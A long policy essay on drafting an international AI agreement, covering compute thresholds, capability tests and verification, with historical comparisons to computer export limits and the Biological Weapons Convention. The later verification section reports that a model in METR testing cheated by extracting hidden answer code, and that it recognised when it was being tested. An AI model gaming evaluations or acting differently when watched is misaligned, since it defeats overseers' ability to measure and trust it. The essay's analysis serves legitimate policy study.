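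The one specific result, on military AI, is recorded only in Bessent's account, which is inconsistent. In the CNBC interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. He then said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that selects its own target in the middle of a battle would break the first rule but might well comply with the second. The two governments would have had to choose between these rules if they had put the agreement in writing.

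The United States and China continued to compete throughout. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The day after the summit, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Trump said that the two countries could build safeguards together, but also said "Whoever wins SI wins".

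### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord of 29 September. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure, but not a penalty in court.

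An outside auditor goes further than what the United States and China promised each other, but how much an auditor can achieve depends on the standard it applies. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with accounting rules that the company did not write. AI companies have an interest in what their internal controls require. If they write those controls themselves, an auditor can check whether the companies follow them, but not whether the controls would have kept hundreds of agents out of Hugging Face.

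The accord is some evidence of what a crisis can achieve domestically, since competing companies and a president who dislikes regulation accepted the principle of outside checks within weeks of a serious incident. Auditors might eventually provide part of the domestic reporting that Triolo considers necessary, if someone requires them to share their findings with the government. But the accord is very little evidence of how states would bargain with each other. All six companies are American, so one government can put pressure on all of them, and none had to accept an auditor answerable to a foreign rival. Nobody has comparable power over both the American and Chinese governments. The accord also cannot commit the United States to anything internationally.

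### Is a thin first text prudent?

The September agreements leave open most of the five choices that an AI agreement has to settle. Neither is known to limit computing power or capabilities. For verification, the companies have their auditors, while the United States and China have only each other's assurances. The incident channel gives its two members equal but very limited rights, and it gives countries such as Australia none. Published models are not explicitly covered, and Bessent's reference to each side's own models leaves it unclear who should give the warning when someone in a third country alters a model that an American or Chinese company released. Either agreement should be easy to change or abandon, because neither is binding.

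A defender of the September approach could reply that this emptiness is deliberate and wise. Nobody knows the right compute threshold, and a number chosen in a hurry might last for decades, so leaving it out avoids locking in a bad one. This approach also lets officials who barely know each other begin with something easy. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that the "low-hanging fruit" is a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Sisson thought that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, judged that the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the current relationship can accommodate.

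This is a good argument for leaving out limits on AI development, but a much weaker one for leaving the channel undefined. The governments could name an office on each side, promise to answer within a day, and list a few examples of incidents worth a call, without committing to any number that might go out of date. The list could be provisional and non-binding, like the IAEA guidelines that the experts of 1986 could draw on, whereas the September statements would give the drafters of a future treaty almost nothing to work from.

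One objection to defining more terms is that a published threshold might encourage governments to stay silent about anything just below it, whereas a vague one leaves room for a cautious official to call. That would be an advantage between governments inclined to share information. Between rivals, vagueness more often makes silence easier to excuse, and Linos and Pegram's evidence on flexible terms suggests that some governments would use that excuse.

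The argument also assumes that the parties will fill the gaps later. The Board of Trade, which the two countries set up to negotiate tariff cuts, is a useful comparison. Trump and Xi agreed to create it at the May summit where they also agreed to the AI dialogue. By September it had settled on $30 billion of goods in each direction for lower tariffs, and it held its first formal meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Its agriculture working group, launched in September, was due to meet for the first time soon.

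The comparison is a little unfair because both governments have employed tariff negotiators for decades. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, also told the newspaper that farm trade is easier to advance than AI and chip controls. But naming a contact office is not hard, and the two governments had not publicly done so six months after agreeing to talk about AI. If they wait until the next serious incident to name one, officials may have to decide whom to call during it.

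## Computing limits and capability definitions that go out of date

Governments have tried to regulate computing power with numerical limits before. From the early 1990s until 2006, American companies needed a licence to sell certain countries any computer that exceeded a set number of MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The limit was meant to keep potential adversaries from getting machines that could help them design nuclear weapons and other arms. Officials struggled to keep it useful, even though they had good access to the computer industry and could raise the limit without negotiating a new treaty.

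### American limits on computer exports

The limit rose repeatedly. In February 1994 the Commerce Department raised the level at which a machine counted as a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994). According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, a new system began in January 1996. For about fifty countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, it set limits of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones. President Clinton announced three more revisions by August 2000, the last of which replaced both figures with a single limit of 28,000. He raised the limit to 85,000 in January 2001, and a year later President Bush raised it to 190,000, 95 times the 1996 limit for military buyers, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002).

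The limit had to rise because manufacturers were selling ordinary computers that exceeded it. The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) justified that July's increase by pointing to servers and workstations, which companies were making by the million every year. The export rules also treated a desktop machine, Apple's new Power Mac G4, as a supercomputer, and Apple publicized this in a 1999 television advertisement that showed tanks surrounding it. When the administration freed computers below 12,300 MTOPS from the restrictions, the trade association CCIA was grateful for "a temporary reprieve".

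In 1997 Congress made the limit harder to change by writing a figure of 2,000 MTOPS into a statute, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers*. The president could raise the figure only after sending Congress a justification and waiting. In August 2000 Clinton decided that, from 26 February 2001, exporters would have to notify the government of sales above 28,000 MTOPS. On 10 January, before that figure took effect, he announced that it would be 85,000 instead, according to the White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001).

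Some limits went unnoticed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) acknowledges that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" a level of 500 MTOPS in one section of the rules while they raised the others. A separate anti-terrorism control still began at 6 MTOPS, about the performance of the Intel 386, a 1985 chip. The bureau kept this limit, converting it to a new unit.

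Raising the limit also could not stop buyers from linking cheap computers together to exceed it. GAO reported that people had used readily available parts to build clusters with up to 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit on a single machine at the time. One of the clusters it pictured was in India, which the limit was supposed to restrict. Clusters were harder to operate than a purpose-built supercomputer because staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand, so the limit still inconvenienced those who evaded it. But in January 2001 the White House concluded that there were "no meaningful or effective control measures for computer hardware". The administration wanted to remove most of the hardware controls, but the 1997 statute required it to keep using MTOPS.

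In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS to carry out a decision of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate their export controls. MTOPS included arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap processors had come to do quickly for multimedia, so it overstated some ordinary computers' usefulness for science by up to a factor of two. The new unit, weighted teraflops, counts only operations on 64-bit numbers. It multiplies the total by 0.9 for the vector processors found in specialised supercomputers and by 0.3 for other processors.

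The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) could not establish why officials had chosen this level over the others they considered, because nobody had documented the steps. Of the 29 computers the Commerce Department had licensed for export under extensive conditions since 2002, 28 could now go to countries such as China and Russia without a licence. The new limit did not last either. Wassenaar members agreed to raise it in December 2009, and the American president sent Congress the required report in February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

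Each increase was arguably the system working as it should, since there is little point in controlling a machine that the buyer can get in a shop. But the system needed constant attention from a government that wanted it to work and could mostly act alone.

Export limits had to rise because computers were getting faster, but an AI agreement's limit on training computation would have to fall, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. Meanwhile, cheaper chips let more people reach the limit, and those people will want it raised. Complaints like those that pushed the MTOPS figure up would therefore push an AI limit in the wrong direction.

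### The numbers in AI laws and draft treaties

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP in total to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents, but may still sell it. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than regulators would expect from its training compute, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as how many people use it. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, through a delegated act that becomes law unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

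President Biden's 2023 reporting rule set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which the Commerce Secretary could revise, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule in January 2025. California's frontier AI law of September 2025 uses the same number to decide which developers have to meet its transparency and reporting duties. A hurried agreement would encourage this kind of copying, although here the number serves similar purposes in both places.

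Draft treaties use computing thresholds to ban training, and the thresholds vary widely. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared four drafts from 2025. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, and Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues above 10^25. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would both ban it above 10^27. They would also cap the speed of computation, at 10^19 and 10^20 operations a second respectively. An installation running continuously at the lower speed would take about three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the cap on speed may matter more in practice than the cap on the total.

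Miotti's own proposed limit rose sharply in two years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban at 10^24 FLOP and regulation from 10^21. It said that dangerous AI would need less computation over time and that the thresholds would have to come down. *A Narrow Path* sets its ban a thousand times higher. The two plans differ in other ways, and the later one requires licences from 10^25, but a likely reason for the increase is that developers were already using more computation. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, they had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and it is hard to persuade governments to ban something that developers have already done dozens of times.

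### What a count of training operations misses

Even the same number can mean different things in two treaties. Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but most developers now train in 16-bit or 8-bit formats. Read literally, his definition would count almost none of the operations in such a training run, and it gives no rate for converting one format into another. The MTOPS unit had the opposite problem, since it gave too much weight to arithmetic on short numbers.

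A count of training operations can also leave out much of what makes a model capable. In reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, a model attempts many problems and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the computation goes into generating the attempts, so a developer who counted only the weight updates could report a much smaller total.

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is harder for a computing limit to cover. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published several small models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with its much larger R1 model. The small models performed far better at mathematics and programming than expected for models of their size. Their computing totals do not include the computation used to train R1, although without R1 they would have needed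 more computation to reach the same level.

Finally, a developer can get better results from a finished model, without further training, by using more computation when it runs. The model can write out long chains of reasoning before answering, or make many attempts and keep the best. Scher and colleagues see the success of this method, beginning with OpenAI's o-series models, as an early sign that a treaty focused on large training runs may become less effective if governments delay.

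The MIRI draft closes several of these gaps through its definitions. A "training run" is any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, so a developer cannot avoid the rules by renaming the work. Parties must count the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit arithmetic gives no advantage. The draft also treats all further training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training, which has a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP. Otherwise a company could take a model it had already trained with 10^25 FLOP and legally add almost another 10^24.

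The version that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It* defines a chip cluster only by its computing speed. The November 2025 version adds a limit on memory, because a group with slower chips and plenty of memory could otherwise take part in an illegal training run spread over many sites. Few negotiators with a ten-week deadline would think to add a memory limit.

The draft's reporting duty begins at 10^22 FLOP, which still leaves gaps. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word. A developer could therefore train a 32-billion-parameter model on about 52 billion tokens, equivalent to several hundred thousand books, before having to report it. If a stronger model had written those tokens, the developer's model could improve greatly. The sixteen H100 chips that anyone may keep outside a monitored facility would be enough for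 the work.

The draft also doesn't say how to count ten successive runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP on the same model. Each is too small to report, though together they come close to the limit on post-training. A lawyer could argue that the ten runs are one computational process, but it would be better for the draft to settle the question. The EU's AI Act counts cumulative computation. Its preamble includes the generation of synthetic data in the total, which would cover at least part of the computation used in distillation.

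The draft's definition of restricted methods leaves out techniques, such as prompting, that use computation when a model is run but do not change its parameters. Scher and colleagues excluded them deliberately, because they want people to be able to keep using existing models and because controls on inference would be more invasive. They concede that such controls would become necessary if someone had already trained a model that was dangerous to run.

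### How long a fixed limit would last

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^25 FLOP of training today, and a treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP. The limit is a tenth of what the capability requires. If algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed by a factor of *r* each year, this margin disappears after log 10 / log *r* years.

| Yearly reduction | Time until the capability fits under the limit | Basis for the rate |
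|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 years | Average for language models, 2012–2023 |
| 6x | 1.3 years | Middle case, slightly above the range for that average |
| 16x | 0.8 years | Lower estimate for models of 2023–2025 |
| 60x | 0.6 years | Higher estimate for models of 2023–2025 |

The rate of 3x in Scher and colleagues' draft comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by Anson Ho and colleagues. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of five to fourteen months. On that interval alone, the limit in the example could last from 1.4 to 3.9 years. Because their data cover only pre-training, this section also includes a rate of 6x, slightly beyond the fast end of their interval, to allow for gains from post-training.

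The two highest rates, 16x and 60x per year, come from a short analysis by Aaron Scher, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher looked at how much less computation recent models needed to match earlier models' scores, and got the two figures by averaging the results in different ways. He warned that the analysis might contain major mistakes. Many of the inputs are outside estimates, because developers often do not publish their training computation, and some small models may score well because their developers trained them with the tests in mind. But he measured roughly what matters for a treaty, which is how quickly a follower can reproduce what a leader has already done, including through distillation.

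A limit might also last longer than these rates imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found that many of the historical gains depended on scale, and that progress for small models had been much slower than researchers had assumed. A treaty that kept all models small might therefore restrict developers to the scale at which progress is slowest. Developers also test new methods in large training runs, which the treaty would forbid. Nobody has observed algorithmic progress under a ban on large training runs, so all four rates describe progress without one.

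The limit could also fail sooner, because progress is uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another invention of that size would immediately use up most of the tenfold margin in the example, and progress at 3x a year would use up the rest in less than four months.

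A computing limit can also become outdated between signature and entry into force, a delay that lasted three years for START. If the computation needed for a given capability fell 3x a year, it would fall 27-fold in that time. By the time a ban at 10^24 FLOP took effect, it would permit capabilities that needed 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at signature. At 6x a year, the fall would be 216-fold. The highest rates are not worth projecting over three years, since nobody knows whether progress that fast could continue for so long.

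Every number tied to the limit would also go out of date. Scher and colleagues point out that if algorithms improve 3x a year, the largest cluster allowed outside monitoring would have to shrink threefold each year to give the same protection. Starting from sixteen H100-equivalents, it would be smaller than a single H100 after three years. The parties would then have to monitor something close to consumer hardware, which the MIRI team considers morally undesirable and possibly unworkable. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computation needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden facilities would fail before the tracking of new chips does.

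### Capability definitions age too

If the concern is what a model can do, a treaty could limit capabilities directly instead of limiting training compute. Better algorithms do not weaken a capability threshold. A ban on models that can design a new pathogen applies whether they took 10^26 FLOP to train or 10^22. But it is hard to write a definition that an official can apply, and the definitions that are easiest to apply tend to go out of date quickly.

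PauseAI, for instance, proposed a threshold that included capabilities "expected to exceed GPT-4", as Scholefield and colleagues report. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it was the most capable model available. Today the same words would cover many routine commercial products, and a government that tried to enforce them would come into conflict with most of the software industry. The EU's AI Act instead defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This definition can't go out of date, but it can exclude models that are still dangerous. A model that could help to make a weapon in 2026 could still do so in 2029, when it might be far from the most advanced.

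A capability definition based on test scores might last little more than a year, although it looks more precise. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, and Epoch declared the test saturated, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*.

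The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the first was on the original 50 problems and the second was on a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI (2026) published the corrected set in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* after an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Such errors can lower a strong model's score, but they cannot explain why the best model solved only one problem in twenty, so most of the change must have come from better models.

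If negotiators in July 2025 had required international monitoring of any model that scored above 50 per cent on Tier 4, the threshold would have seemed remote, and it would have affected no existing model. The best models passed it within about fourteen months, less time than most treaties take to enter into force. The rule would still work as a minimum, because later models would also exceed 50 per cent. But the parties could no longer use the test to tell a strong model from a much stronger one, and as cheap models also passed 50 per cent, the monitoring would spread to more developers. The parties would need a harder test, which someone would have to write and both sides would have to accept.

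The test itself can also turn out to be faulty. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and OpenAI helped to create it in 2024 as a more reliable version of an earlier test. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The company had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, or about one in six of the full set, had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that had memorised the expected answers might therefore reach a legal threshold of 90 per cent, while one that solved every problem in its own way might not.

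OpenAI could drop the test with an announcement. If a treaty had named the test, dropping it would have required the consent of governments, some of which might have preferred to keep a broken test that their own models passed. The parties would also have had to agree on how to run the test, since the tools and prompts given to a model can change its score considerably.

Drafters can define capabilities in general terms instead of by test scores. The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition will not go out of date, but nobody can safely test for it. The draft therefore adds that unauthorised development beyond its other limits shall be assumed to aim at superintelligence. In practice, inspectors would still have to count computing operations and chips.

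### What it costs to make the limits last

The strongest reason to keep compute thresholds, despite all this, is that they apply before a model exists, since a developer can estimate the FLOP in advance. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those until a developer has trained the model, and by then it may be too late.

However, a count of operations reveals little about a model's purpose. A very large model for weather forecasting or drug discovery could need more computation than a small general model that is much more dangerous. The MIRI draft lets its technical body make exceptions for medicine, self-driving vehicles and other safe uses, but each exception requires a judgement about capability, which the count was supposed to avoid. Reviewing a run in advance is also intrusive. Above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to disclose all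 of its training code and give inspectors supervised access to its data before starting. This would be a lot to ask of a company whose code is its main advantage, especially if one of the inspectors came from a rival state.

Another answer is to set the limit low enough to leave a margin. Scher and colleagues set theirs slightly below the compute used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. As a precedent for limits below current levels, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required navies to scrap ships they already owned. A low limit helps, but each tenfold reduction adds only a fixed delay at a given rate of progress. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would delay a given capability about 6.3 years longer than a ban at 10^27 if progress ran at 3x a year, and about 1.7 years longer at 60x.

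Gaining those years would mean giving up whatever good the forbidden models would have done. A low limit also affects many more people. As chips get cheaper, more university departments and small companies will own enough of them to reach the draft's reporting threshold. They would have the same complaint as the computer makers of the 1990s, and governments that had banned the most advanced models might struggle to explain why they were also inspecting a laboratory with one rack of chips. Negotiators in a hurry would probably find a middling number more attractive than a low one, because industry would accept it more easily and its weakness would not become obvious until the talks were over.

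The remaining option is to slow algorithmic progress. The MIRI draft would ban research that advances general AI capabilities and let medium-sized training runs use only techniques on an approved list. If such restrictions cut the yearly reduction from 3x to 1.5x, the limit in the worked example would last 5.7 years instead of 2.1. It is unknown whether they could. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of research bans to future work, and a ban might slow progress much less if it drove research into secret government programmes than if researchers broadly accepted it.

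The restrictions on research would have the most serious drawbacks of any measure in the agreement. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which would make enforcement manageable. But enforcement would include interviewing researchers, gathering intelligence on them and rewarding colleagues who report them, and a government could use the same powers to harass its scientists. Much of the forbidden work would also have had harmless uses, since a method that makes training cheaper helps hospitals as well as weapons programmes.

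The parties would also have to define the forbidden research, and that definition could go out of date too. The MIRI draft currently restricts certain kinds of machine learning, and Scher and colleagues expect that the restrictions may have to extend to other approaches. They warn that a different approach would probably need far less computation than current methods. A limit on FLOP would do little to stop it, and the officials who maintained the list of restricted research might not add it until someone had shown that it worked.

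## Promises about capabilities that no one can check

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but gives no one the right to inspect a laboratory. Haste does not explain the omission, since Britain proposed a draft in July 1969, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical texts in August 1971, and no crisis was forcing them to finish. But a hurried AI agreement would probably contain the same kind of promise, that no party will build a particular dangerous thing. For 17 years after the convention took effect, other governments could not establish whether the Soviet Union was keeping its promise.

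### A ban defined by purpose

Article I of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids the parties to develop, produce or keep biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may therefore grow a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The wording is broad enough to cover genetically engineered microbes, which scientists were only beginning to make in 1972. But anyone who found the bacterium would still have to work out what its owner intended to do with it.

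The parties promise to consult one another about problems instead of providing for inspections. Any party can also complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, as a permanent member, could veto an investigation. France abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the text, partly because it thought the controls were inadequate, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, an official history published with the text.

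The same history helps explain why most governments accepted the gap. The United States argued that a ban on biological weapons should not have to wait for one on chemical weapons, which armies had used in modern wars and many states kept as a deterrent. Those states would not give up chemical weapons without reliable assurance that others were doing the same. Governments could more easily accept an unverified promise about weapons they thought they could do without. Few governments think they can do without advanced AI, so an AI agreement would be closer to the chemical weapons ban, which was not signed until 1993 and provided for inspections.

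The Soviet Union decided to start a new biological weapons programme at about the time it was negotiating the convention. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971 and the programme's start to about 1972. Its scientists, many of whom worked for the programme's civilian branch, Biopreparat, used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons than natural strains. President Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme after the Soviet Union dissolved, and in 1992 he admitted that it had violated the convention. Under President Putin, senior officials have again claimed that the programme was purely defensive.

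Foreign governments had suspected this for years. In 1984 the United States formally accused the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive biological weapons programme, in a report quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. But according to Chas (2022), the programme's full extent became known only in the 1990s, after two defections. The official documents are still secret, so Zilinskas had to rely largely on former Biopreparat employees, who were not senior enough to know how the leadership had made its decisions.

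The lack of inspections also hurt the side that was complying. In the late 1960s the American government ran a covert disinformation campaign which falsely implied that it had a secret biological weapons programme. According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a book by Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas, the campaign may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. President Nixon had in fact renounced the weapons in 1969. In January 1976 the heads of all federal departments and agencies certified full compliance, but they did so only to the American president, which gave Soviet officials who distrusted Washington little reason to believe them.

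The suspicion persisted after the Soviet Union collapsed. According to The Washington Times (2025), an American compliance report still maintained in 2025 that Russia has an offensive programme descended from the Soviet one.

### The attempt to add inspections later

Governments tried to repair the Biological Weapons Convention. They agreed in 1986 to exchange data about their laboratories, had experts study possible verification measures in 1992 and 1993, and began negotiating a binding protocol in 1995. By 2001 they had a 343-page draft full of disputed passages, which the chairman condensed into a 218-page compromise. On 25 July that year, the American negotiator, Ambassador Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that his government could not support the text, even with changes (International Information Programs, *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"*,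 2001).

Mahley's main argument was about the number of sites inspectors would have to cover. The ingredients for chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. Inspectors can list these plants and visit each one regularly, and an unlisted plant is suspicious in itself. By contrast, almost any biological facility of some size could be diverted to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing.

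The protocol would therefore have required governments to declare only some sites, and inspectors would have regularly visited only some of those. Mahley gave no figures, but suppose that governments had to declare a tenth of relevant sites and that inspectors visited a tenth of those each year. The average site would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of a visit each year, and a government with something to hide would use a site it did not have to declare. American officials had also concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not yield useful, accurate or complete information. Visits to innocent sites could also expose commercial secrets and weaken defences against biological attack.

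The United States was the only country at the talks that did not support the protocol, according to an official quoted by Whitehair and Brugger in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in the Clinton White House, wrote that the previous administration would have "embraced" it. The talks might still have failed without the American rejection, because some delegations wanted existing export controls dissolved in return. That December, a conference to review the convention broke up in uproar after the United States proposed ending the negotiating process (Brugger, *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*), and the convention still has no inspectors.

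Negotiators rushing to conclude an AI agreement would be tempted to sign a broad ban and leave verification for later, as governments did with the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Negotiations on a verification protocol for that treaty did not begin until more than twenty years later. The delay probably made agreement harder, because governments had already accepted the ban and could no longer offer it in exchange for inspections.

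### What an inspector would measure

Suppose an AI agreement contains the clause "no party shall develop a model able to do X", where X is completing software projects that would take a skilled programmer a 40-hour week. This clause has an advantage over the 1972 wording, because an inspector can test what a model does without guessing what anyone intends.

METR, the organisation that later investigated the attack on Hugging Face, measures almost exactly this. It gives a model many software tasks and estimates the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs to do it, that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the time horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running.

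In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how the tester scores such attempts.

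| How METR scores the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Result under a 40-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Permitted |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Banned, but very uncertain |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Banned |

All three methods can be defended. If the clause is about honest programming work, cheating attempts should count as failures. But the drafters might worry more about a model that breaks into its own test than about one that fails it. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

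METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based on the general trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This was sensible for a research organisation, but in a treaty dispute a Chinese inspector would have to accept an American company's own figures, or an American inspector a Chinese company's.

A clause would also have to specify how reliably the model must succeed. A 50% success rate may be too strict a standard for a harmless skill and much too lenient for a dangerous one, since an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success.

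A second result from 2026 depends on the evaluation harness, meaning the software, tools and prompts through which a model takes a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that players must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the benchmark's makers tested the model with two harnesses in September. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that less is lost. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter.

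The testers also varied how much reasoning the model did before each move. Its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter. A treaty that banned models scoring above 80 per cent would therefore allow Astra at every level of reasoning if it were tested in the Standard harness, and ban it at every level if the same weights were tested in the Provider Adapter.

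ARC Prize regards both results as valid measures of different things. The Standard harness compares companies' models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows how a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. A treaty concerned with danger should use the second kind of test, because anyone who misused the model would give it the best tools available, though no one can know what those tools are before someone builds them.

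Even developers can be wrong about what their own models can do. OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI investigated because it wanted a higher score, whereas a company close to a treaty limit would have good reason not to investigate.

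Results from different harnesses are also easy to confuse. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only the lower figure came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage made this comparison. A government that made the same mistake might accuse a rival of a sudden leap in capability when part of the gain came from a change of software.

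The parties could avoid some of this by agreeing on one harness, a number of attempts and a rule for handling cheating. That would make their results comparable, but the clause would then ban a score rather than an ability. A more basic problem is that no test can prove a model lacks an ability. If the model succeeds, that is strong evidence that it has the ability, but a failure shows only that this test, with these tools, did not bring it out. A party accused under the clause would still have to prove that its model does not have the banned ability by any means.

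### Whether the inspector has the right model

The inspector also needs to know which model to test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), treats this as one of the main difficulties of testing another country's AI, along with keeping the test secure for both sides. Some chips have protected areas that run only code both sides have approved, which could confirm that the tested weights are the ones in use. But existing chips may not be secure enough to resist a well-resourced state.

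METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an outside evaluator depends on the developer's cooperation. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model and another with fewer restrictions, let it read the model's raw reasoning, and told it about incidents inside the company. In exchange, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR reports that this requirement did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight.

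A treaty inspector would often face a less willing host. The sample clause bans developing a model, so it covers models a company or ministry uses only internally. An outsider may not know such a model exists, and an inspector can't test a model that nobody has declared. Mahley found the same weakness in the biological protocol, except that a model is a file and doesn't need its own building.

Models can also recognise tests. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently in ordinary use, which makes a low score less reassuring. METR took some comfort from the model's open misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.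 METR thinks that ruling this out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which is probably what a government would be least willing to grant to inspectors from a rival state.

### What can be checked about chips

The MIRI draft and several other proposals rely mainly on hardware instead. Chips are physical objects, and a large training run needs thousands of them.

Koopmanschap and Barten analysed eight such proposals in July 2026. They start from the principle that if anyone has enough computing capacity to break an agreement, that capacity must be under monitoring, and they divide the work into three sub-problems:

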